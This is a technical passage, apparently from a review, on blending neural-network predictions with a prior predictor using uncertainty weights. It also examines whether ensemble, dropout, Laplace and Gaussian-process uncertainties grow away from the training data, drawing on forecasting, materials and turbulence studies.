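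If a predictor is biased, its weight should depend on its mean squared error, not just its variance. Suppose a simulator's predictions are too high by 2 on average, with a random error of variance 1. Its mean squared error is $2^2 + 1 = 5$. If the network is unbiased and has an error variance of 5, each should get half the weight, and the blend's mean squared error is 2.5. A user who enters only the simulator's variance of 1 gives the simulator five sixths of the weight, and the blend's mean squared error rises to 3.6. Subtracting the bias first would lower it to 0.83, but estimating the bias takes measurements from the region in question, and usually there are none.

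### When the two predictors make the same mistakes

Bates and Granger allowed for correlated errors in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), the paper that made combining forecasts a subject of its own. The correlation here is between the network's error and the prior's error at the same input, not between errors at different inputs as in the last section. If it equals $\rho$, the mean squared error gains a term:

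$$\mathrm{MSE}(w) = w^2 v_{\mathrm{net}} + (1-w)^2 v_{\mathrm{prior}} + 2w(1-w)\,\rho\sqrt{v_{\mathrm{net}} v_{\mathrm{prior}}}$$

and the best share becomes

$$w^* = \frac{v_{\mathrm{prior}} - \rho\sqrt{v_{\mathrm{net}} v_{\mathrm{prior}}}}{v_{\mathrm{net}} + v_{\mathrm{prior}} - 2\rho\sqrt{v_{\mathrm{net}} v_{\mathrm{prior}}}}$$

Suppose two predictors each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. By symmetry, each still gets half the weight, so the blended mean is as good as it can be. But its true error variance is $(1 + 1 + 1.6)/4 = 0.9$, while the precision formula gives 0.5. If the errors are Gaussian, a 95% interval based on the formula's variance would contain the truth only about 86% of the time.

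Bates and Granger's own example has this problem. They compared two statistical methods for predicting the passenger miles flown in each month of 1953. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints their table, in which the two methods have mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and a plain average of the two has 150. The two methods' monthly errors have a correlation of about 0.56 (measured around zero). If the errors had been uncorrelated, the average would have had a mean squared error of about 96.

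A network and a simulator can share errors for several reasons. The most direct is that the network was pretrained on output from the same simulator that serves as the prior predictor. Where measurements run out, the network still follows what it learned from the simulator, including the simulator's mistakes, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right. Both may also leave out the same physical effect. Tuning the prior on the training labels can also correlate their errors. Nisonoff and colleagues used training and validation labels to choose the Rosetta score cutoff between stable and unstable proteins and to rescale the solubility index, but this probably creates little correlation because it sets only one or two numbers.

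In *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than fifty years of research, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) say that forecast errors are usually highly correlated because people build forecasts from overlapping data with similar methods. In *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?*, Ihsine and Ihsine (2026) measured these correlations for predictions of how much work software projects would take. Across four datasets, the errors of the three models they trained (a regression, a random forest and a method that looks up similar past projects) had pairwise correlations of 0.54 to 0.97. One dataset also contained estimates that people had made at the time, whose errors had correlations of only 0.31 to 0.34 with the models' errors. A prior predictor that doesn't depend on the training data is more like the human estimates, though even their errors were somewhat correlated with the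 models'.

A modest correlation between the predictors' errors matters most when one predictor is much worse than the other. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the best weights for two predictors lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger. Far from its training data, a network might have an error standard deviation of 5, against 1 for the prior, which puts the limit at 0.2. If the correlation is 0.5, the best network weight is −0.07, which moves the combined prediction slightly away from the network's. The precision formula instead gives the network a weight of 0.04, and the blend's mean squared error is 1.15, a little worse than the prior's 1.

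Claeskens and colleagues give a general upper limit on how much ignoring the correlation can raise the mean squared error. For two predictors, it simplifies to a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ compared with the best weights. Ignoring a correlation of 0.5 can therefore raise the error by at most a third, while ignoring one of 0.8 can raise it to at most 2.8 times the minimum.

The alternative is to estimate $\rho$ from past errors, which is difficult. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimated weight grows as $1/(1-\rho^2)$, so the weight is least reliable when the correlation is high. Bates and Granger suggested ignoring correlations, and Wang and colleagues report that large comparisons in the 1970s and 1980s supported this. It is often sensible, then, to leave correlation out of the weights. However, leaving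 a positive correlation out of the blended variance makes the blend look more certain than it is.

### What overconfidence and underconfidence cost

The table shows what happens when the errors are again uncorrelated and the prior's variance of 1 is correct, but the network's variance is wrong. The network's true error variance is 25 far from its data and 0.01 near its data.

| Network | True variance | Reported variance | Share $w$ | Blend's MSE | Best possible MSE |
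|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far, overconfident | 25 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 16.04 | 0.96 |
| Far, underconfident | 25 | 250 | 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Near, overconfident | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Near, underconfident | 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Overconfidence far from the data does the most harm. The blend's mean squared error is 16, compared with 1 for the prior alone. The blended variance is only 0.2, so a user would expect errors of about 0.45 but get errors of about 4. Underconfidence near the data raises the mean squared error from 0.01 for the network alone to 0.25 for the blend, which is still better than the prior. In the other two rows, the network's variance is wrong by a factor of 10 or 100, but this barely increases the blend's error.

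The cost of any wrong share follows from the parabola. Its height above the minimum is

$$\mathrm{MSE}(w) - \mathrm{MSE}(w^*) = (w - w^*)^2\,(v_{\mathrm{net}} + v_{\mathrm{prior}})$$

An error in the share therefore costs most where one of the predictors is very bad.

The parabola also shows when blending is worth doing at all. A share of zero means using the prior alone, so subtract that case from the general one:

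$$\mathrm{MSE}(w) - v_{\mathrm{prior}} = w\,\big[\,w\,(v_{\mathrm{net}} + v_{\mathrm{prior}}) - 2v_{\mathrm{prior}}\,\big]$$

For positive $w$ this is negative exactly when $w < 2v_{\mathrm{prior}}/(v_{\mathrm{net}} + v_{\mathrm{prior}})$, which is $2w^*$. The blend beats the prior alone exactly when the network's share is less than twice its best value. If the prior's variance is correct, this is the same as

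$$\sigma_{\mathrm{net}}^2 > \frac{v_{\mathrm{net}} - v_{\mathrm{prior}}}{2}$$

In the example, the network's true variance is 25, and the blend beats the prior if the network reports a variance above 12. In standard deviations, a reported 3.5 is enough when the true value is 5. If the network is at least as accurate as the prior, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the blend beats the prior whatever variance the network reports.

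The other end of the parabola gives the limit for underconfidence. Near the data, where the true variance is 0.01, the blend beats the network alone only if the reported variance is below about 0.02. Nisonoff and colleagues are right that their method's gains depend on calibrated uncertainty, but the calibration doesn't have to be exact. When one predictor is far better than the other, the blend still beats both if the network's variance is wrong by up to about a factor of two.

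These limits also explain why overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence. Underconfidence makes the network's share too small, between 0 and $w^*$, where the mean squared error is at most $v_{\mathrm{prior}}$, the error of the prior alone. Overconfidence puts the share between $w^*$ and 1, where the error is bounded only by $v_{\mathrm{net}}$, the error of the network alone. This bound is low near the data, but far away it may grow without limit, and the blend's error can grow with it.

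Whether it does depends on how the reported variance changes with distance. Suppose the network's standard deviation is always a tenth of what it should be. Where the true error variance is 1, the network gets nearly all the weight, but this does little harm. Where the true variance is 100, the reported variance is 1, so the network gets half the weight and the blend's mean squared error is about 25. Much further out, where the true variance is a million, the reported variance is 10,000. The network then gets so little weight that the blend's error is 1.01, close to the prior's error of 1. A constant factor of overconfidence therefore does most of its harm at intermediate distances. If the reported variance levels off while the network's errors keep growing, as in the last section, the blend's error keeps growing too.

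Positive correlation lowers $w^*$, the network's share from Bates and Granger's formula, whenever the network is the worse predictor. This makes the conditions stricter, because the network's share must still stay below $2w^*$ for the blend to beat the prior alone. If $w^*$ is zero or negative, as in the example with a correlation of 0.5, giving the network any positive share makes the prediction worse than the prior alone.

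### When the two predictions disagree

The blended variance doesn't depend on the distance between the two predictions, so it can't reveal that the network is overconfident. Suppose the network predicts 10 ± 0.5 and the prior predicts 0 ± 1. The blend is 8 ± 0.45, a narrow range that excludes both predictions. If both uncertainties were right and the errors were independent, the gap between the predictions would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 + 1} \approx 1.1$. The actual gap is about nine times that, so at least one of those assumptions is wrong.

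The formula ignores the gap because multiplying two Gaussians treats both predictions as sound evidence about the same number. A mixture makes a different assumption, that one of the two predictors is right and nobody knows which. It adds the distributions instead of multiplying them:

$$p(f) = w\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_{\mathrm{net}}, \sigma_{\mathrm{net}}^2) + (1-w)\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_{\mathrm{prior}}, \sigma_{\mathrm{prior}}^2)$$

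Statisticians call this a linear pool, and Wang and colleagues trace it back to at least 1961. With the same $w$, its mean is the same as the blend's. Its variance is

$$w\,\sigma_{\mathrm{net}}^2 + (1-w)\,\sigma_{\mathrm{prior}}^2 + w(1-w)\,(\mu_{\mathrm{net}} - \mu_{\mathrm{prior}})^2$$

The last term accounts for the disagreement. In the example it equals 16, and the mixture gives 8 ± 4.0. The distribution has two peaks, with 80% of the probability around 10, 20% around 0, and almost none at 8. For someone deciding whether to make a protein, this is much more useful than 8 ± 0.45.

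However, the mixture is too cautious when the stated variances are right. The true mean squared error of a weighted average is

$$w\,v_{\mathrm{net}} + (1-w)\,v_{\mathrm{prior}} - w(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_{\mathrm{net}} - \mu_{\mathrm{prior}})^2\big]$$

The disagreement is subtracted because predictions that differ have errors that partly cancel, but the mixture adds it to its variance. If two predictors each have a true error variance of 1 and their errors are independent, their average has a true error variance of 0.5. The product gives exactly 0.5, while the mixture gives 1.5 on average. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.8, the true error variance of the average is 0.9. The product still gives 0.5, while the mixture gives 1.1 on average, which is closer.

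The mixture also does not fully correct for an overconfident network. In the first row of the table above, the blend's true mean squared error is 16. The typical squared gap between the predictions is 26, which gives the mixture an average variance of about 4.6. This is far better than the product's 0.2 but still too small. The mixture's larger variance can indicate the error, but the mean prediction is unchanged, so reducing the error requires a better network share.

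### The forecast combination puzzle

In forecasting, carefully estimated weights often do worse than a plain average. The economists Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, but Elliott points out that Bates and Granger had already noticed how well simple averages perform when forecast combination was new.

The usual explanation is that estimating the weights adds error of its own. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, supported this with simulations and a new look at some of Stock and Watson's results. Claeskens and colleagues worked out the theory. If the estimated weight $\hat{w}$ is independent of the two predictions $y_1$ and $y_2$, and correct on average, the variance of the combination increases by

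$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{w})\;\mathrm{Var}(y_1 - y_2)$$

For example, take two predictors with independent errors of variance 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give an error variance of 0.6. A plain average gives 0.625, only 0.025 more. Here $\mathrm{Var}(y_1 - y_2)$ is 2.5, so an estimated weight with a standard error above 0.1 does worse on average than the plain average. With Gaussian errors, reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 23 past errors from each predictor. Estimating a correlation as well makes the weight noisier.

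Other researchers attribute less of the problem to the weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes two further causes. The process being forecast may change, which makes old weights wrong, or all the forecasts may be so weak that the best weights are nearly equal anyway. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that, to a first approximation, estimating the weights adds no sampling variability to the standard tests that compare forecasts. Most of the variability comes from fitting the forecasting models, and it can easily hide the effect of even quite different weights. The two papers disagree about the mechanism, but in both, elaborate weighting helps little when the predictors are about equally good.

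The puzzle still appears in recent data. When Liu and Vasnev combined six professional forecasters' predictions of US unemployment, the plain average had a mean squared error of 0.1563, against 0.1613 for estimated optimal weights. The average's errors tended to persist from one quarter to the next, and adding half of the previous error to the new forecast cut the mean squared error to 0.0802. This correction assumes that the last outcome is already known, and most of the gain disappeared when Liu and Vasnev used only figures published in time. Still, the result suggests that a shared bias can matter more than the choice of weights.

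Estimated weights sometimes work well. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) estimated the weights for a mixture of a seasonal and a shorter-range weather forecast, and the mixture predicted better than either forecast alone.

A plain average is a bad choice when one predictor is much better than the rest. In the dataset where Ihsine and Ihsine had human estimates, these had an average error of 0.239 on a logarithmic scale, far lower than any of the three models. Averaging all four equally raised the error by 90%, to 0.455. Weighting by inverse mean squared error, the closest equivalent of the precision formula, still raised it by 33%. One likely reason is that the formula treats errors as independent, while the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.92. A rule that accounted for the correlations and kept all weights positive had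 an error within 5% of that of the human estimates. On the other three datasets, where no predictor was much better than the rest, every rule reduced the error by 1% to 9%, but none of these reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero.

In a blend of a network and a prior predictor, the weights matter a great deal far from the data. With error variances of 25 and 1 there, a plain average would have a mean squared error of 6.5, against 0.96 for the best weights. The puzzle applies mainly at intermediate distances, where the network and the prior predictor are about equally accurate and a plain average is already close to the best. Most forecast combinations use one set of weights estimated from past errors, but the blend computes a new weight at every input from the network's estimated uncertainty, with no record of errors there to check that estimate against.

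That stated uncertainty is itself an estimate, and with a deep ensemble of five networks it is a noisy one. Suppose the true variance of the ensemble's error is 25 and that of the prior's error is 1. Suppose also that the five predictions at an input are independent draws from a Gaussian with a variance of 25. The ensemble is then neither overconfident nor underconfident by design, but five draws sometimes land close together by chance. About a third of the time, their variance falls below 12, the point at which the blend stops beating the prior. Averaged over all draws, the blend's mean squared error is about 1.16, slightly worse than the prior alone. More networks would reduce this noise, but not any error that all of them share.

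## Does a network's uncertainty grow away from its training data?

A network's uncertainty usually grows at first as inputs move away from its training data, but in several experiments it stopped growing or fell while the errors kept increasing. How far the growth continues depends mainly on the method that computes the uncertainty and on whether the network predicts a number or a class.

### How each method behaves far from the data

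A deep ensemble's uncertainty is the disagreement between its members, and nothing in their training makes them disagree about unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) separates the epistemic uncertainty of classifiers into a part that comes from the particular training sample and a part that comes from randomness in training. An ensemble captures only the second part, because its members share one training set, but this was the larger part in the paper's experiments.

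Their theory assumes that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities. If no setting does, every member can make the same mistake, and their disagreement won't reveal it. Suppose each member's error is a shared amount $b$ plus an independent error with variance $\tau^2$. The average of $M$ members then has a mean squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{M}$$

while the disagreement estimates only $\tau^2$. With $b = 5$, $\tau = 1$ and five members, the mean squared error is 25.2 and the reported variance is about 1.

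Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. For each prediction it switches off hidden units at random, each with probability $p$, repeats this many times, and takes the spread of the outputs as epistemic uncertainty. For a network with one hidden layer, output weights $a_j$ and hidden units $\varphi_j(x)$, the variance is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j a_j^2\,\varphi_j(x)^2$$

With ReLU units, this variance grows with the square of the distance once the input is far enough away, as the Laplace variance does. But the training data affect the variance only through the trained weights, and the user chooses $p$. With the same weights, raising $p$ from 0.1% to 10% multiplies every variance by 111.

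The formula also shows why dropout's uncertainty may not rise in a gap between two clusters of data. The square of a ReLU unit is a convex function, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, and a sum of convex functions is also convex. The variance in the gap therefore can't exceed the larger of the variances at the two clusters. This argument applies only to networks with one hidden layer. Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, illustrate the desired behavior with a sine curve that has no data between 4 and 6, where the uncertainty should peak in the middle. An ensemble's uncertainty can also stay low in such a gap if all its members join the two clusters with nearly the same curve.

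The Laplace approximation doesn't depend on separate networks making different predictions, but it covers only the area around one solution and leaves out very different networks that fit the data equally well. Its uncertainty also depends strongly on weight decay, because the variance of a weight that the data don't constrain is the inverse of the weight-decay strength. Changing that setting therefore changes the uncertainty far from the data.

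A Gaussian process takes distance into account directly. With the common squared-exponential kernel, two inputs become unrelated as they move apart:

$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The variance at $x$ is $s^2$ minus a reduction due to the training data. Many multiples of $\ell$ from the data, this reduction is close to zero, so the variance levels off at its maximum, $s^2$, and the prediction returns to the mean function. Researchers call a method distance-aware if its uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

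### Why classifiers are different

The predictions of a regression ensemble's members can keep diverging as inputs get farther from the training data, but classifiers output probabilities, which can differ by at most 1.

The limit that Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved for the confidence of two-class ReLU classifiers, mentioned earlier, comes from a short calculation. If the last layer's weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean $\theta^*$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the output before conversion to a probability has mean $m = \theta^{*\top}\phi$ and variance $v = \phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi$, where $\phi$ is the vector of features. A standard approximation gives the averaged probability as

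$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

The mean can't exceed $\lVert\theta^*\rVert\,\lVert\phi\rVert$, and the variance is at least $\lambda_{\min}\lVert\phi\rVert^2$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. The size of the features cancels, so the confidence never exceeds

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\lVert\theta^*\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right)$$

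This confidence is below 1, whereas an ordinary ReLU classifier can approach complete certainty. But it may still be high. For example, if the mean settles at three times the standard deviation, the classifier remains 99% confident however far the input is from the training data.

*On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (Ulmer, 2024) shows that four common uncertainty measures for ReLU classifiers, including ensembles, converge to fixed values as one input feature grows and the others stay fixed. The result first appeared in *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020). A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each, so the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There the outputs grow toward plus or minus infinity, but converting them to probabilities flattens them, so the predicted probabilities stop changing. The four measures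 are the highest class probability, the entropy of the prediction, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, and the mutual information. Mutual information is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty in classifiers, and it is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities.

The mutual information can settle at a high value or a low one. Suppose five networks each come to predict one of two classes with certainty. If all five predict the same class, the mutual information is zero. If they split three to two, it is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1. In both cases it stays the same however much farther the input moves, so it doesn't measure distance from the training data.

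The theorem assumes that only one feature grows and that every feature affects every output in the final region. About 6% of the points violated the second assumption when Ulmer plotted a classifier on a simple two-dimensional problem. In the experiments, single networks, dropout and ordinary ensembles all had large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were less apparent in an anchored ensemble, which pulls each member toward its own random draw from the prior and so keeps the members more diverse.

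Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested how often this matters. They generated two datasets, each with two classes and two input features. The data lay mostly within a radius of about 30 in the first dataset and 20 in the second. They then evaluated classifiers at radii of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000. Near the data, all the methods were fairly well calibrated. Far away, ReLU networks were almost certain of one class and their estimated uncertainties were near zero, whether they used ensembles or dropout. The main exception was one ensemble whose members happened to diverge. In the second dataset, the networks' confident predictions far from the data matched the true frequencies almost perfectly, but only because the true function happened to continue the way the networks did.

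A Gaussian process gave probabilities of about 0.5 and high uncertainty at both distances. It failed on a third dataset, in which the two classes were identical. As the training data increased, fitting the kernel pushed $s^2$ toward zero, which made the uncertainty small everywhere. Switching the networks from ReLU to tanh raised their uncertainty far from the data, but not consistently.

The variance of a classifier's outputs before they become probabilities can grow away from the training data, as it does in regression. Someone blending a classifier with a prior predictor could therefore combine the outputs at that stage.

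### Carbon under pressure

Regression networks avoid the ceiling on probabilities, but their uncertainty can still level off. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, provide a detailed test, which they later revised and extended. An interatomic potential predicts a material's energy, and the force on each atom, from the positions of the atoms. Kurniawan and colleagues used 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms, in diamond, graphite and one or two layers of graphene, with energies and forces from quantum-mechanical calculations. They trained on 90% of these and built four ensembles of 100 models each:

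- Bootstrap: 100 networks, each with its own random resample of the training data.
- Random initialization: 100 networks with the same data and different starting weights.
- Dropout: one network with 100 random patterns of missing units, at a rate of 10%.
- Snapshot: one network, saved at 100 points late in its training.

On the remaining 10%, the energy errors were only 6 to 9 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, and the average uncertainties were about as large as the average errors. The correlation between uncertainty and error was mostly weak. It was strongest for the bootstrap ensemble, though that ensemble was often overconfident about forces.

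Kurniawan and colleagues then squeezed and stretched the crystals by up to 10% and compared the predicted energies with quantum-mechanical ones. For graphene and graphite, the predictions were good near the natural spacing, but further away the errors grew faster than the uncertainty. The predictions for diamond were much worse. Most of the true energies lay more than one standard deviation from the prediction, and in all four ensembles the predicted energy flattened out instead of rising when the crystal stretched. The training set contained diamond, but its arrangements overlapped very little with the squeezed and stretched ones.

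Even further from the training data, the uncertainty leveled off or fell while the errors continued to grow. This happened with every ensemble and all three materials, although graphene and graphite had to be deformed by up to 20% before it appeared. Some of the uncertainties from SchNet, a different kind of network that treats the atoms as a graph, also leveled off. A blend of the network and a physics-based potential, weighted by such an uncertainty, would shift toward the potential as extrapolation began. If the uncertainty then fell, the blend would shift back toward the network as the network's predictions got worse.

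The uncertainty may fall because the tanh activation function flattens out for large inputs. Kurniawan and colleagues checked this on graphene with the bootstrap ensemble. At a spacing of 2.3 ångströms, where the uncertainty was fairly high, the last hidden layer's outputs were spread out. At 2.0 ångströms, the uncertainty was lower and most outputs had reached tanh's limits of −1 or 1, as expected. But outputs also sat at those limits near the natural spacing, well inside the training data, so this saturation isn't specific to extreme extrapolation. In addition, SchNet's standard activation function has no upper limit. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that saturation may contribute to the fall but doesn't fully explain it.

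Raising the dropout rate widened the uncertainty for stretched diamond and, in this case, improved the predictions. It made little difference for compressed diamond, and at a rate of 80% the network could no longer learn the energy curve. So a wider spread is easy to obtain, but it doesn't necessarily appear where the errors are.

### A fluid-dynamics test with a more favorable result

Grogan and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about ensembles. They trained networks to imitate a known formula for a turbulence closure, which supplies a fluid simulation with the effects of turbulence that it does not calculate directly. The formula has three outputs and two inputs, which measure how fast the fluid is straining and rotating. Because the formula is known, they could calculate the exact error everywhere. The formula has two regimes, depending on the sign of a quantity $D$. They trained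 each method on one regime and tested it on a grid of 490,000 points covering both.

The table gives the root mean squared errors and the negative log-likelihoods, in millions. The negative log-likelihood is lower for better predictions and penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Variational inference here means fitting one Gaussian distribution over all the network's weights.

| Method | Error, trained on $D \ge 0$ | Error, trained on $D \le 0$ | Neg. log-likelihood, $D \ge 0$ | Neg. log-likelihood, $D \le 0$ |
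|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.018 | 0.028 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| Approximate Gaussian process | 0.021 | 0.059 | −4.1 | 8.8 |
| Deep ensemble of 40 | 0.038 | 0.041 | −5.9 | −5.5 |
| Variational inference | 0.028 | 0.082 | −2.8 | −2.0 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.059 | 1,174 | 22,610 |

The ensemble's error was below 0.0005 when it was trained on data from both regimes, so leaving out one regime raised the error at least eightyfold. The ensemble still had the best likelihood in both cases. Its uncertainty rose in the unfamiliar region, but not enough, and it was overconfident at the border of the training data.

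In the second case, the largest errors were not at the points furthest from the data. The ensemble's uncertainty matched this pattern better than the other methods' uncertainty, which mostly rose with distance alone. A function can be harder to predict just beyond the data than far from them, so distance is an imperfect guide to error. If the uncertainty estimate depended only on distance, a blend would discard some good predictions.

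Dropout did extremely badly, and a likely reason is the low dropout rate. Grogan and colleagues report a rate of 0.1% in a network with about 60 hidden units. At that rate, about 94% of the random passes switch off no units, so those passes all give the same prediction and the network looks almost certain. Their result is weak evidence about dropout at the higher rates that other researchers use.

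Several differences between the carbon and turbulence studies could explain their different conclusions. The turbulence networks used ReLU units, whose predictions can keep diverging, and had only two inputs. The carbon networks used tanh and received a detailed description of each atom's surroundings. Kurniawan and colleagues also pushed their crystals step by step into more extreme states, which let them see the uncertainty rise and then fall.

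### Uncertainty collapse in larger networks

Larger networks usually predict better, but the members of an ensemble of them may also disagree less, including on unfamiliar inputs. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse and first explains it for an ensemble whose members are each the average of $M$ networks. If single networks' predictions have variance $\tau^2$, these averages have variance $\tau^2/M$. With 64 networks in each average, the standard deviation across members is an eighth of that across single networks, even with no additional data.

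Kirsch trained 24 image classifiers and grouped them in this way. The training data contained no photographs of house numbers. As the groups grew, the disagreement between the groups on such photographs shrank toward zero. This disagreement also became slightly less useful for telling those photographs apart from familiar images.

The hypothesis is that a wide network does something similar internally, because each layer averages over many units. Kirsch found that in ensembles of ten digit classifiers, wider networks disagreed less with one another, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch also split one wide network into ten different sub-networks, which disagreed about as much as a separately trained ensemble. These findings are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it, and similar experiments on large vision models had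 mixed results.

In the digit experiment, however, the wider ensembles were slightly better at telling clothing from digits. Detecting unfamiliar inputs well is not enough to show that an uncertainty is suitable for blending. Detection only requires the uncertainty to be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, while blending also requires it to be the right size. Dividing every variance by 100 would not change which inputs have higher uncertainty, but it can raise the network's share of the blend from 0.04 to 0.80, as in the earlier example of overconfidence far from the data.

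Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured the collapse more systematically. They argue that a larger model should have more epistemic uncertainty, because more functions fit the same data. They compared ensembles of networks of different sizes on three image datasets, using from 0.5% to 100% of the training data. Moving to the next smaller size should have reduced the uncertainty, but did so in at most 17% of comparisons, and in none for handwritten digits.

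Their remedy, the conflictual loss, gives each member of the ensemble a slight preference for a different class. This is equivalent to adding one fictitious example of that class for every 20 real ones. With it, uncertainty rose with size in at least 96% of comparisons, and accuracy did not fall. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, got better at detecting unfamiliar images, but those trained on digits got slightly worse. Grefsrud and colleagues later tested the conflictual loss and found that its uncertainty far from the data was still close to zero. The fictitious examples have the same inputs as the real ones, so the loss encourages disagreement near the data, while the ReLU units still determine how the networks extrapolate.

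### When unfamiliar inputs look familiar

A network may discard the information that makes an input unusual, giving an unfamiliar input nearly the same internal features as a familiar one. This is called feature collapse. Any uncertainty estimate that depends only on those features will then be low for the unfamiliar input.

Suppose a network for proteins has a separate input for each possible amino acid at each position, and the training proteins never vary at position 80. The inputs for new amino acids there are always zero during training, so the data never change the weights attached to them, and weight decay shrinks those weights toward zero. After enough training, a protein with a mutation at position 80 has almost the same features as one without it. The mutation then has almost no effect on the predictions of any ensemble member, so the members' predictions agree. A last-layer Laplace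 approximation also misses the mutation. A Laplace approximation over all the layers can detect it, because the data have not determined the weights for the new amino acids and the variance of those weights is still large.

One remedy is to make each layer preserve distances. Many networks use layers of the form $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If $g$ never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor $c < 1$, then

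$$(1-c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

and two different inputs can't end up with the same features. A method called SNGP enforces a limit of this kind and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, so that its uncertainty depends on distance between features. The guarantee weakens with depth, however. With $c = 0.5$ and ten layers, the features could still be a thousand times closer together than the inputs. Preserving distance also doesn't mean preserving the right distance, since two images can differ in many pixels and show the same thing.

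Feature-density methods instead measure how common an input's features are. For example, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits a mixture of Gaussians to the features of the training data and treats inputs with low density as unfamiliar. A user has to convert the density before using it to set the weights in a blend, because it isn't a variance in the units of the prediction.

Ulmer compared eight models on text in English, Danish and Finnish, including versions of the language model BERT with SNGP and DDU. Pretrained models and ensembles gave the best results overall. The SNGP version was among the weaker models on the tasks themselves. For some models, more training data made the uncertainty on unfamiliar text less reliable. Distance-aware features are a sensible response to feature collapse, but they don't reliably beat an ensemble.

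### Why calibration on familiar data doesn't carry over

The simplest remedy for overconfidence is to multiply every predicted variance by a constant. The constant is the average, over some validation data, of each squared error divided by its predicted variance. If it is 4, the errors are twice as large as the predicted standard deviations, and multiplying the variances by 4 corrects this on average.

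Multiplying the network's variance by a constant fitted on a validation set corrects its uncertainty only for data like that set. Suppose the network predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 near the training data, where its errors are also about 0.1, and 0.5 far away, where its errors are about 5. A validation set from near the training data gives a factor of 1, which changes nothing. The predictions far away need a factor of 100, but that would raise the standard deviation near the data to 1, which is ten times too large. Where the uncertainty falls as errors grow, as with carbon, no constant can help, because multiplying by a constant doesn't change which predictions are the most uncertain.

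Noise weakens the check further. If a network's epistemic variance near the data is 0.01 and the noise variance is 1, the total variance is 1.01. An epistemic variance ten times as large would raise the total to only 1.10. A validation set measures only the total, so it can easily miss a large error in the epistemic variance, which sets the network's weight.

Grefsrud and colleagues give a more basic reason why calibration and caution are different properties. Suppose someone has observed $N$ outcomes at an input, of which $S$ belonged to class 1. Bayes' rule with a symmetric prior estimates the probability of class 1 as

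$$\frac{S + \alpha}{N + 2\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the prior. Only $\alpha = 0$ gives an estimate that is correct on average, which is what calibration tests reward. But after a single observation of class 1, it gives a probability of 1 with no uncertainty. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives a more sensible two thirds. With 7,000 out of 10,000, the two estimates are 0.7 and 0.69996, so no realistic test on plentiful data could tell them apart. They differ only where data are scarce, and such inputs contribute little to an average over a test set.

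Fellaji and colleagues note the same weakness in temperature scaling, the usual way to recalibrate a classifier. It generally works well on familiar data but falls short when the data change. A better validation set is a whole region held out of training. For example, a protein engineer with data on single and double mutants could train only on the single mutants and choose the scaling factor from the errors on the double mutants. This measures overconfidence one mutation beyond the training data, though the factor may still be too small for proteins with ten mutations.

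### Training for high uncertainty

Instead of correcting the uncertainty afterwards, one can train the network to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. Noise contrastive priors, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2018, do this without collecting any. During training, they add random noise to each real input $x$ to make an altered input $\tilde{x}$. The network has to fit the label at $x$ and also to give a wide distribution, chosen in advance, at $\tilde{x}$:

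$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\mathrm{wide}}(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}) \,\big\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ weights the second term. Near the training data, the real labels outweigh that term. Hafner and colleagues reported that the method prevented overfitting outside the training data and gave uncertainties useful for choosing which new examples to label, including on a large dataset of flight delays.

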